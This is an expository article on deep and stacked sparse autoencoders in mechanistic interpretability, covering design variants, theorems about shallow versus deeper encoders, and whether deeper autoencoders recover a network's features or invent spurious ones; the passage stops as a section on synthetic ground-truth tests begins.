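# Deep and stacked sparse autoencoders: do they find hierarchical features or invent them?

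## Sparse autoencoders and the ways of making them deeper

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, network to break that activity into parts that a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network does by taking its internal computation apart. Most SAEs have a single layer of units between input and output. From 2024 onwards, several groups added layers, some to get a more accurate decomposition and others to arrange units from the general to the specific. The added layers also let the autoencoder do more computation of its own, which raises doubt about whether a unit with a clear meaning reflects something in the network under study or was created by the autoencoder.

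### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model still used in many interpretability experiments, each activation has 768 numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents in those numbers, such as the text being in Arabic or the current word being a surname.

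A neuron is a single position in the list. Researchers rarely find one neuron per feature, though that would be the most convenient arrangement. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

One explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum,

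x ≈ b + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

where each g is the direction of one feature, each a is the strength of that feature on the current token (zero if it is absent), and b is a constant offset. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles. If small deviations from a right angle are acceptable, however, it has room for exponentially more, as O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, recall from a standard result in geometry. The price is interference, since a reading taken along one direction picks up a little of its neighbours. The network can tolerate this as long as few features are present at once, and most features are indeed absent from most tokens.

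Superposition remains a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Researchers have also challenged the assumption that features simply add together, and some of the deeper designs below were built because their makers rejected it.

### The shallow autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a long list, the task is to recover both the list and, for each activation, the few entries in use. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap approximate way of doing it. Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the SAE have m units, called latents, with m usually much larger than n. The encoder computes

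z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here b is a vector of n numbers that centres the activation, E is a matrix with m rows and n columns, c is a vector of m offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is the sparse code, with one number per latent. Latent i has its own row eᵢ in E and is active when x − b lies far enough along eᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = b + Dz = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

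D is an n × m matrix whose columns d₁ to dₘ make up the dictionary. When latent i is active, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction x̂. The latent is said to "write" the direction dᵢ, which is the same on every token, whatever the values of the other latents.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small, on average over a great many activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the code's entries and so pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their autoencoders with this loss. They kept the dictionary vectors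 at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D. They also used the same vectors in the encoder and the decoder, reasoning that the vector that detects a feature should be nearly the same as the one that defines it. Many later SAEs drop that constraint.

An L1 penalty also shrinks latents that ought to be strongly active. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty, keeping only the k largest entries of the code and setting the rest to zero. The number of active latents on a token, written L0, is then k. JumpReLU SAEs instead give each latent a learned threshold and penalise L0 itself, so the count can differ from token to token and researchers report an average. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU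 SAEs with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents on a small Qwen3 model, aiming for an L0 of 80 or 160. At an L0 of 80, about one in 800 latents in the larger dictionary is active on an average token.

Squared error means little without a scale, so most papers divide it by the variance of the activations and report the fraction of variance explained or unexplained. Researchers also replace the activation inside the language model with x̂ and measure how much worse the model then predicts the next token. Both measures improve as L0 rises, so researchers compare SAEs at equal L0 or plot the whole trade-off curve. Neither measure shows that a latent corresponds to a feature, because a more flexible autoencoder can reconstruct activations better for reasons unrelated to how the network organises them.

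Training also leaves some latents dead, meaning that they never activate over a long run of inputs. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Dead latents waste capacity and complicate comparisons, because two SAEs with the same nominal dictionary size may have very different numbers of working latents. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Other groups add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

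Much of the literature calls latents "features". *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "feature" for the output of a single SAE unit. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, introduced "latent" for the learned directions to distinguish them from the features that supposedly make up the model's own representations. This distinction is essential for deeper SAEs because the dispute is about whether their latents are features.

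### What "deeper" can mean

The shallow design is still common. *Priors in Time* (2025) notes that the encoder is typically a single hidden layer across the ReLU, top-k and JumpReLU families, and Peng and colleagues describe top-k SAEs with one encoder layer and one decoder layer as a common choice. Researchers have made SAEs deeper in quite different ways, and "deep" or "multi-layer" can refer to any of them. The most important difference for interpretation is what happens to the direction a latent writes.

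| Design | From activation to reconstruction | What an active latent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow SAE | Linear map and threshold, then linear map | One fixed direction |
| (a) Non-linear encoder, linear decoder | Hidden layers, sparse layer, then linear map | One fixed direction; only the condition for being active becomes more complex |
| (b) Non-linear layers on both sides of one sparse layer | Hidden layers, sparse layer, more hidden layers | No fixed direction; the contribution depends on the other active latents |
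| (c) Sparse layers stacked on codes | A second SAE compresses and rebuilds the first one's code, which the first decoder then turns into an activation | A fixed mixture of first-level latents, and so a fixed direction if no threshold stands between the two decoders |
| (c) Sparse layers stacked on residual errors | A second SAE works on what the first failed to rebuild; the two outputs add up | One fixed direction at each level |
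| (c) Sparse layers stacked on decoder directions | A second SAE takes the first one's dictionary vectors as its inputs | A fixed direction, which helps to rebuild dictionary vectors rather than activations |
| (d) Second level gated by the first | Each first-level latent has a small SAE of its own, which runs only when that latent is active | A fixed direction, always on top of the parent latent's direction |

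Design (a) changes only how a latent becomes active. In the "MLP" version that O'Neill and colleagues tested, the encoder is a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of alternating linear maps and non-linearities, and the decoder is the same as in a shallow SAE. They point out that this still allows steering, in which a researcher pushes the language model's activation along dᵢ and watches its output change.

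A deeper encoder still lets a latent activate under conditions that a shallow encoder cannot represent. Suppose that a network represents "this text is in French" and "this text is a contract" as two directions. A shallow latent can be active when either property is present or, with a higher threshold, only when both are. It can also be active only for French texts that are not contracts. But it cannot be active for texts with exactly one of the two properties and inactive for texts with both or neither, because a single flat boundary cannot separate the first two cases from the other two. One hidden layer in the encoder is enough to remove that limit.

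Design (b) also gives up the fixed direction. Abraham (2025), in *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, built SAEs of this kind, with the sparse layer between smaller non-sparse ones. In its simplest form the decoder computes x̂ = V·ReLU(Uz + u) + v, where U and V are matrices and u and v are offsets. Each latent feeds a set of shared hidden units, and whether each unit is on depends on the whole code. The effect on x̂ of a small increase in latent i can still be computed for a single token, but it can be a different vector on another token where other latents are active. The latent therefore has no single dictionary entry that a researcher could inspect, compare with other directions or use for steering on every token. In an exchange under his post, Abraham conceded that the extra non-linearities obscure how a latent relates to the mechanisms before and after it in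 the model, but thought this might be acceptable when the aim is only to see when latents activate.

Some researchers want this dependence on context. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the encoder linear and makes only the decoder non-linear, by adding terms for pairs and triples of latents. Besides the usual zᵢdᵢ for each latent, the decoder adds a vector for each pair, proportional to the product zᵢzⱼ, which is zero unless both latents are active. In the paper's example, a "star" latent and a "coffee" latent contribute the same two vectors to a linear decoder's output whether the text is about Starbucks or merely mentions stars and coffee, so a shallow SAE needs a separate latent for the brand. A pair term can supply the missing part of the meaning. Tens of thousands of latents form too many pairs to handle separately, so PolySAE routes all interactions through a small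 shared set of directions, typically 64. Because the interactions are explicit polynomial terms, a reader can at least look up what a given pair contributes, which the hidden layers of design (b) do not allow.

Stacking, design (c), means using two or more sparse layers. In the version that stacks on codes, the second SAE's input is the first SAE's list of active latents, not the model's activations. If a second-level latent has decoder column h, and no threshold is applied between the two decoders, it decodes to Dh in activation space, so it can only be a weighted sum of first-level directions.

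Stacking SAEs on residual errors adds less depth than it appears to. The first SAE produces x̂₁, the second works on the remainder x − x̂₁, and the final reconstruction is the sum of both outputs. Since both decoders are linear, the result is in effect one large dictionary whose latents switch on in stages, much like older greedy algorithms that repeatedly pick the best-fitting direction and subtract it. Its effect is therefore similar to that of design (a). The evidence for it is thin. A commenter under Abraham's post reported an informal test that stacked top-k layers "ResNet-style", presumably with each layer adding to a running total, on one layer of a tiny language model. Going from one to five layers cut the unexplained variance by 84% (the commenter wrote "explained", but evidently meant "unexplained"). The commenter also reported similar gains from making a single layer five times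 wider, with five times the k.

The remaining two designs are intended from the start to capture hierarchy. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second SAE on the columns of D, so that the "truck" and "jeep" directions might share a "vehicle" latent. A second-level latent is active for a dictionary vector rather than for a token. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses gating, design (d). The direction for "corgi" is the direction for "dog" plus a correction that the SAE can apply only when the "dog" latent is already active.

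Despite its name, the "multi-layer SAE" of Lawson and colleagues is a shallow SAE with a single hidden layer. The name refers to its training data, which come from every layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Because transformers largely carry information forward from layer to layer, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent that switched on at some layer for a given token to stay on in later layers. Instead, a latent was usually active at only one layer for any given token, but that layer differed between tokens. A latent's spread across layers was about a hundred times greater over many tokens than on a single token.

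### How strong should the encoder be?

The first SAEs were simple partly by design. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classic dictionary-learning methods, which search for the best sparse code of each activation separately, and decided against them. One reason was that an SAE scales easily to very large datasets, and theirs had 8 billion activations. They also worried that search might be "too strong" and recover features from the activations that "the model itself cannot access". Finding the exact sparse code is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and a network does not do it between one layer and the next. An SAE closely resembles the MLP layers of a language model, which consist of a linear map, a simple non-linearity and another linear map, so it should be about as good as the model at pulling features out of superposition.

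This is an argument from resemblance. Bricken and colleagues raised it as a concern but did not show experimentally that a stronger method recovers features inaccessible to the model. It also fits their own case imperfectly. They trained the SAE on activations inside the only MLP block of a one-layer transformer. The model has no hidden layer after that block, so even a shallow encoder has a non-linear step that nothing downstream can match. In a large model, by contrast, the many layers after a mid-network activation can together compute things that a shallow encoder, with its single linear map and threshold, cannot.

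O'Neill and colleagues reply directly to this worry, calling the restriction "overly restrictive" because a transformer's representations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. This is a fair description of how activations are produced, but it doesn't fully answer Bricken and colleagues, who were concerned with what the model can extract from an activation afterwards. A long computation may well leave its result in a form that one linear map can read, in which case a stronger encoder adds nothing. If the result is tangled with others, the later layers may or may not untangle it, and an autoencoder's success in untangling it doesn't show whether they do.

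The simple encoder can miss the best code, though. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the SAE as amortised inference, meaning that it applies one fast learned function to every input instead of running a new search for each activation. The amortisation gap is the difference between the code this function gives and the best code an unrestricted search would find. A more expressive encoder can narrow the gap, but the resulting codes are not necessarily more faithful to the network.

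### Three standings of a deep latent

If a deep SAE finds an interpretable latent that no shallow SAE found, that latent may be a regrouping of linear features. For example, court reports tend to mention judges, defendants and verdicts together. If the network has a direction for each, the SAE can use fewer active latents by representing all three with one. Abraham suggested this kind of explanation for his own results, in which the non-sparse layers might group co-occurring features in the encoder and ungroup them in the decoder. On this account, the network still represents the individual features in superposition, but the grouping may exist only in the autoencoder.

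The latent may instead come from separating superposed features better. Take three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and roughly (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), each of length one. When the first two are present at strength 1 and the third is absent, the activation is (1, 1, 0). An encoder that reads along the same three directions gets 1, 1 and 1.2, so its strongest reading is for the absent feature. With only three features in three dimensions, different reading directions would fix this. When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of directions removes every overlap, because m readings of n numbers cannot all vary independently if m is larger than n. An encoder with further steps can check whether the first two features already account for the activation and, if they do, leave the third latent off. The SAE then identifies the network's features more accurately, without any change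 in the features themselves. O'Neill and colleagues hope that stronger encoders will do this.

A latent may also be spurious, meaning that the encoder computes a pattern the network neither represents nor uses. One example is a latent for "French or a contract, but not both" in a network that never draws that distinction. The activation contains both ingredients and one hidden layer can combine them, so the latent can activate reliably and have a clear description. Someone auditing the model would then credit it with a concept it does not have. Training does not prevent this, because the loss depends only on reconstruction quality and sparsity, not on what the network does with the activation next. A shallow SAE can also have spurious latents, since it can form simple combinations by thresholding a sum. Depth increases both the range of spurious patterns an encoder can compute and the range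 of superposed features it can separate. A single deep SAE may well contain latents of all these kinds.

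## What can be proved about deeper encoders and decoders

The mathematical case for deeper encoders starts from a theorem about shallow ones. O'Neill and colleagues proved that when activations are exact sums of a few feature directions, one linear map followed by a ReLU cannot always recover which features are present and how strongly, even if the activation contains enough information to determine this. An objection to depth is that the loss rewards a sparse code whether or not it matches the network's features. This objection is much stronger when the decoder is also non-linear.

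### Why a shallow encoder must miss some codes

Suppose that the network has m features, of which at most K are present at once, with K at least 2. The true code a lists their strengths. The activation is x = Ga, where the columns of the n × m matrix G are the feature directions and n is smaller than m. The theorem also assumes that G roughly preserves the length of every sparse code (the restricted isometry property) and that n is at least about K log(m/K). Under such conditions x determines a, according to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. O'Neill and colleagues allow negative strengths and ask for recovery up to sign. The proof is easier to follow with non-negative codes and no offsets:

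1. The encoder's readings before the ReLU are p = Ex = EGa. Write W for EG. This is an m × m matrix, but its rank is at most n, because everything passes through the n numbers of the activation.
2. Suppose that only feature i is present, at strength 1. The readings are then column i of W. For the ReLU to return the right code, entry i must be 1 and every other entry must be zero or negative.
3. Now suppose that features i and j are both present at strength 1. The readings are the sum of columns i and j, so reading i is 1 + Wᵢⱼ. It must equal 1, so Wᵢⱼ = 0.
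4. The same goes for every pair, so W is the identity matrix, which has rank m. Since m is larger than n, this contradicts step 1.

When only one feature is active, negative overlaps between directions do no harm because the ReLU removes them. When two features are active at once, the ReLU no longer removes the overlap between them. Adding an offset does not help, because it shifts reading i equally in steps 2 and 3, so Wᵢⱼ still has to be zero. Top-k and JumpReLU encoders also pass an active latent's reading through unchanged, so the argument applies to them too.

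The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code in a single pass, and its conclusion can change if any of these conditions is relaxed. O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier proofs that one-layer encoders recover most codes from a suitable random distribution if their weights start close to the true dictionary, but such encoders can still fail on some codes. The theorem also does not quantify the gap, which might be negligible on the inputs that matter. The argument does not extend to further passes because the output of the first ReLU is no longer a linear function of a.

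The smallest example has three features in a plane, with non-negative strengths and unit directions 120 degrees apart, so any two directions have a dot product of −½. Suppose the encoder is the transposed dictionary, so that each latent's reading is the dot product of the input with its feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are (1, −½, −½) and the ReLU returns the correct code, (1, 0, 0). For the code (1, 1, 0), each present feature lowers the other's reading by ½, so the readings are (½, ½, −1). The ReLU then returns (½, ½, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this code but make the single-feature codes twice as large as they should be.

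A second non-linear step handles both. It subtracts the smallest reading from each reading and multiplies by 2/3, giving (2/3)(pᵢ − min p). This turns (½, ½, −1) into exactly (1, 1, 0). The step works for every code with at least one absent feature, because reading i equals (3/2)aᵢ minus half the total strength. An absent feature has the smallest reading, which is minus half the total, so subtracting it leaves (3/2)aᵢ. ReLU units can compute the minimum, since min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v), but three numbers take two such operations in succession.

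The correction depends on the assumption that one feature is absent. If the network had produced the code (2, 2, 1), the activation would be the same as for (1, 1, 0), because the three directions sum to zero. The encoder would return (1, 1, 0), the reconstruction would be perfect, and the loss would not reveal the mistake.

### Depth as repeated correction

Sparse coding had a practical version of this problem long before SAEs. The standard search algorithm, ISTA (iterative shrinkage-thresholding), starts from an empty code and repeats

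z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

where η is a step size and S shrinks every entry and sets small ones to zero. Each round rebuilds the activation from the current code, takes the part still unexplained, reads that remainder along all the dictionary directions and adjusts the code. Since z starts at zero, the first round is S(ηDᵀx), which is a shallow encoder.

The search can take many rounds. To make it fast enough for real-time pattern recognition, Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, fixed the number of rounds and turned each one into a layer of a neural network called LISTA ("learned ISTA"). The update above has the form S(Px + Qz), with P = ηDᵀ and Q = I − ηDᵀD. In LISTA, training chooses P, Q and the thresholds instead of deriving them from D.

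The three directions in the plane show what the extra rounds do. Take the code (1, 0.4, 0), with a weak second feature, and run the untrained update with η = 1 and a plain ReLU in place of S:

| Round | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a shallow encoder) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0 |
| True code | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The shallow encoder misses the second feature because the first pushes the second's reading below zero. After the second round has subtracted most of the first feature, the second can be detected. Statisticians call this "explaining away", meaning that once one cause accounts for part of the evidence, the estimates of the other causes change. Gregor and LeCun report that their system performs an approximate form of it. A companion version, modelled on a different search algorithm, reached the same approximation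 error as the original with a tenth of the computation.

Moreau and Bruna (2016) later studied why learning speeds up the search. The accelerated version of ISTA is optimal within a broad class of general-purpose methods, but these methods ignore the structure of the particular problem and the distribution of the inputs, both of which a trained encoder can exploit. But this dependence on the training inputs can hurt when features appear in combinations that were rare in training. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) stresses this weakness of learned encoders, contrasting them with a search run afresh on each activation, which does not depend on what was common in training.

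LISTA is also more constrained than the MLP encoder that O'Neill and colleagues tested. Each of its layers has the form of a correction to a sparse code, whereas an MLP's hidden layers can compute anything that lowers the loss. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, adds a further constraint by tying the correction matrices to the decoder's dictionary. His IHT-SAE starts with an ordinary top-k encoder and then corrects the code several times, keeping at most k latents after each round.

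On real networks, more rounds helped in one case but not the other. Vompa trained the autoencoders with 32 active latents and three random seeds. On activations from CLIP, an image model, sixteen rounds raised the variance explained from 70% to 76% and roughly halved the damage to the model's output when the reconstruction replaced the activation. On Qwen3-4B, a language model, the variance explained was already 99.9% and did not improve, while the damage, measured in next-token loss, grew from 0.10 to 0.13. A greedy encoder that picks and subtracts one direction at a time reduced the damage to 0.04. Vompa attributes this to a few very large coefficients in the language model's activations, which a greedy search removes first. The theorem guarantees that some better encoder exists for exactly sparse data, but is little help in choosing one for a given network.

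### How much a linear reading can separate

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, measure the advantage of non-linear recovery in dimensions. They distinguish linear representation, the weighted sum assumed so far, from linear accessibility, where a fixed probe vector for each feature recovers its strength through a dot product. The first does not guarantee the second. They ask how many dimensions n a network needs to hold m features if at most k are present at once and the recovered strengths must be nearly right on every such input:

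- Non-linear recovery needs only on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, by classical compressed sensing.
- Linear recovery needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and on the order of k² log m is enough.

The square comes from the worst case. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n. If k present features all push one reading the same way, the error is about k/√n, and keeping it small requires n to grow with k². The lower bound holds for any choice of directions, even if a feature's probe vector differs from the direction in which the network writes it. Garg and colleagues show that when n is too small, there must be some feature whose probe is disturbed by many others, with enough of them pushing in the same direction to ruin the reading.

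They also prove that adding an offset and an increasing activation function doesn't change the scaling when features are either on or off. Such a function preserves the order of the readings, so it can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it only if the linear reading already did. The linear bound therefore applies to a shallow SAE encoder with a ReLU.

Using these formulas, Barin-Pacela and colleagues get about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery, given a million features with 100 present at once. A typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two, so deeper encoders would succeed on real models where shallow ones fail.

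The figures leave out all constants, which are large here. With the constants included and an allowed error of one half, Garg and colleagues' explicit construction for linear recovery would need over two million dimensions, more than the number of features it is supposed to compress. Their lower bound for graded strengths has a side condition, which at these numbers requires an allowed error of about 2.2 when no strength exceeds 1. The lower bound for on-off features has a looser condition, which these numbers meet. Garg and colleagues were mainly interested in much sparser inputs, with k growing no faster than the logarithm of m. The calculation shows how the two requirements scale, but it is not a reliable estimate for any particular model.

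A network also need not handle the worst case. Vompa fixes which features are present, draws the directions at random and asks for recovery with high probability. Interfering overlaps then have random signs and partly cancel, so the total error grows like √k instead of k, and on the order of k log m dimensions are enough even for linear recovery. His formula, without noise, is

n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

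where ε is the allowed error and δ the chance of failure. With a million features, an error of one half and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,000 dimensions for 100 present features and about 3,100 for 20. These are sufficient numbers, and fewer may do. Whether a model with 4,096 dimensions is too crowded for linear reading thus depends heavily on how many features are present at once, which nobody knows for real models. It also depends on how far real feature directions are from random.

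Dense superposition would also make features harder for the network itself to read. If no linear probe can isolate a feature, the next layer cannot pick it out in a single step. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle perform LISTA-like inference over several layers, so they could use features packed more densely than a shallow SAE can read. He calls the connection to what language models do speculative.

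### What the loss rewards

All these results assume that the encoder's target is the true code. In practice, the encoder is trained to minimize a loss, and the true code need not have the lowest loss. Suppose two independent features are either on or off, and each is present on half of all tokens. With one latent per feature, the mean L0 is 1, because a token is equally likely to have neither feature, only the first, only the second, or both. Now suppose there is instead one latent for "first only", one for "second only" and one for "both", which outputs g₁ + g₂. Exactly one latent is active on three quarters of tokens and none on the rest, so the mean L0 falls to 0.75 while the reconstruction remains perfect.

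This code needs no depth. If the two directions are at right angles and have length one, the readings are a₁ and a₂, and a shallow encoder can compute

ReLU(a₁ − a₂), ReLU(a₂ − a₁) and ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

which are the three latents required. An L1 penalty favours the combination code too, though by less. With dictionary vectors of length one, the "both" latent has a strength of √2 and the average penalty falls from 1 to 0.85. With more on-off features that the encoder can read cleanly, a shallow latent can still pick out any single combination, much as a flat cut can remove any one corner of a cube.

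Extra encoder layers therefore do not create the incentive. They only let latents represent combinations that a shallow encoder cannot detect, and with a linear decoder, most of those combinations do not help lower the training loss. For example, the latent for "French or a contract, but not both" has to add the same vector on French texts that are not contracts and on contracts that are not French, even though the activations for these two groups contain different directions. Other latents would have to make up the difference, which would raise L0.

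The incentive also depends on the data. For two independent features, each present on 1% of tokens, the combination code lowers the mean L0 only from 0.02 to 0.0199, and it uses a latent that could have represented another feature. The saving is much larger for features that nearly always occur together.

A non-linear decoder can change which latents the loss favours. Suppose that 40% of texts are French contracts, 40% are neither French nor contracts, 10% are French but not contracts, and 10% are contracts but not French. With one latent for "French" and one for "contract", the mean L0 is 1. If a latent for "exactly one of the two" replaces the "French" latent, it is active on 20% of texts and "contract" on 50%, so the mean L0 falls to 0.7 with the same number of latents. The two latents still determine all four cases, so a decoder with a hidden layer can rebuild every activation exactly.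 A linear decoder cannot, because when both latents are active, the sum of their vectors doesn't match the activation for a contract that isn't French. When the encoder and decoder are both deep, the loss therefore favours a latent for a distinction that the network may never make.

### When one latent can index the whole dataset

If nothing limits the decoder, a single latent can encode any finite set of activations exactly. Given N different activations, there is a direction e along which their projections all differ. Let the only latent be z = ReLU(e·x + c), with c large enough to keep z positive for all of them. Each activation then has its own value of z, so a decoder with one hidden layer of N − 1 ReLU units can reconstruct all N exactly by interpolating linearly between them in order of z. L0 is 1 on every token, but the latent serves only as an index of the activations. If the penalty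 is L1, it can be made arbitrarily small by scaling the latent down and having the decoder scale it back up.

No one trains a decoder that large. For the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, it would need nearly 8 billion hidden units and would fail badly on new text. Testing reconstruction on held-out activations is therefore a useful check against memorising. But it does not rule out the "exactly one of the two" code above, which works as well on new text as on the training text.

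Independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent hidden variables from observed mixtures of them, ran into this difficulty earlier. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if the mixing can be non-linear without restriction, independence does not determine the hidden variables. For example, we can stretch each of two independent variables until it follows a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees leaves two independent normal variables, and undoing the stretching restores the original distributions. Each new variable depends on both of the old ones, but a decoder that reverses these steps produces exactly the same data. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks trained without labels to separate the factors behind their data. Without assumptions about both the model and the data, there is no way to tell whether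 such a network has separated the factors or thoroughly mixed them.

Sparsity blocks this rotation, since continuous stretching cannot turn a variable that is usually zero into a normally distributed one. But it doesn't solve the general problem, because the index code and the "exactly one of the two" code are both at least as sparse as the true code, so an L0 penalty does not favor the true code over them.

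### What a linear decoder restores

A linear decoder alone does not make the features identifiable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that x = Ga can be rewritten as x = (GM)(M⁻¹a) for any invertible matrix M, which gives a different dictionary and different codes for the same activations. Linearity and sparsity together can remove this ambiguity, and the result comes in two stages.

The first stage is to determine whether each activation has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. Two codes with at most k active entries differ in at most 2k places. If two different codes gave the same activation, some combination of at most 2k dictionary vectors would cancel out. So if no set of 2k dictionary vectors can cancel, every k-sparse code is unique, and an unrestricted search can find it in principle. The three directions in a plane fail this test for two active features because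 they cancel when added together. The example worked only because its strengths could not be negative. Otherwise, the activation for (1, 1, 0) would also have the sparser code (0, 0, −1).

The second stage concerns whether the activations also determine the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a result of this kind. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of M features with non-negative strengths, and that the dictionary keeps sparse codes well apart. They also assume that the codes are rich, meaning that every set of K features occurs together with strengths that vary freely. Any sparse dictionary that reproduces all the activations must then sometimes use at least K latents, however large it is, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M vectors. If it has exactly M vectors and never uses more than K latents, it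 is the true dictionary in a different order.

The theorem allows the encoder to be any function that returns a sparse code, so it is the best available defence of design (a), a deep encoder with a linear decoder. If the assumptions hold and the autoencoder is as economical as the true dictionary, extra encoder layers cannot make its latents spurious.

On-off features are not rich in this sense, which is why the combination code was not ruled out. Whenever both features were present, they had the same strengths, so one fixed direction, g₁ + g₂, could replace them. If their strengths vary independently, a single latent cannot reproduce both 0.3g₁ + 0.9g₂ on one token and 0.8g₁ + 0.2g₂ on another. Peng and colleagues illustrate the pressure towards separate features with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until they need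 to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

Real SAEs reconstruct only approximately, minimise average rather than maximum L0, and probably have fewer latents than the network has features. A second theorem in the same paper allows for some of this. It shows that a dictionary that is too small still approximately recovers features that are sufficiently common compared with all those that don't fit, as long as its error is close to the best possible, its sparsity is right and each feature sometimes appears without any other given feature. According to the theory, the recovered features should reappear in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues found that, in top-k SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the dictionary directions had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. That fits the theory, but the SAEs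 were all shallow and trained on the same data. They could also match because they learned the same combinations of features, if those combinations are common in the data and efficient to encode.

Parent and child features remain partly undetermined even with a linear decoder. Suppose that "corgi" is present only when "dog" is. Then for any number t that keeps the strengths non-negative,

a_dog g_dog + a_corgi g_corgi = (a_dog + t a_corgi) g_dog + a_corgi (g_corgi − t g_dog)

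Both sides give the same activation with the same number of active latents, and for t ≥ 0 each latent is active on the same tokens. The data can determine when "corgi" is active but not its direction, because any amount of the "dog" direction can move between the two latents. If an SAE represents "corgi" as "dog" plus a correction, that choice among equivalent descriptions comes from its design. When t is negative, the "dog" strength can reach zero on corgi texts. This is one proposed source of feature absorption, in which a parent latent is inactive on tokens that its child covers.

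### Sparse codes in several layers

Stacked SAEs raise the question of uniqueness at every level. The closest theory predates them and comes from work on image-recognition networks. Papyan, Romano and Elad, in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016), model a signal as a sparse code over one dictionary, that code as a sparser description over a second dictionary, and so on:

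x = D₁z₁, z₁ = D₂z₂, z₂ = D₃z₃, …

Every zₗ must be sparse. The paper focuses on convolutional networks, where small dictionaries repeat across an image, but says its analysis also holds for fully connected ones.

If the dictionaries are known, uniqueness can be proved one level at a time. If D₁ meets the single-level condition, x determines z₁. If D₂ also meets it, z₁ determines z₂, and so on up the levels. A common sufficient condition is that there are fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active entries, where μ is the largest overlap between two different vectors in the dictionary. If μ = 0.1, this allows at most five active entries. SAEs for language models often far exceed this limit, with dozens of active latents.

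*Towards an understanding of CNNs* (2018) describes Papyan, Romano and Elad's conditions as worst-case and studies recovery when the dictionaries include random matrices. *Convergence Analysis for Deep Sparse Coding via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) extends the uniqueness and stability results to a more general layered model.

Replacing the search at each level with one linear map and a ReLU produces the ordinary forward pass of a neural network, with the transposed dictionaries as weights. Papyan, Romano and Elad use this to explain what an image network's layers compute, and they show that a small disturbance in the input causes only a bounded change in the recovered codes. In their setting, the deep network encodes images that have a layered structure. In interpretability, a stacked SAE is also a deep encoder, but its input is another network's activations, and it is disputed whether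 those have a layered structure.

For a stacked SAE without a threshold between its decoders, the uniqueness results assume that the network's feature codes are themselves sums of a few recurring groups. If the network's features form a flat list instead, there is no true second-level code to recover. Some of the first layer's latents will still often occur together, and a second sparse layer trained on the first layer's codes can lower its L0 by giving each common combination its own latent.

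## Tests on data where the true features are known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an autoencoder against, but researchers can make artificial activations from features they know. They choose a dictionary of feature directions, decide which features each example contains and how strongly, and add up the directions. They train the autoencoder on the sums alone, then compare its latents with the original features. A latent that follows one of those features has recovered it, while a latent that follows none of them was invented by the autoencoder, even if it behaves regularly.

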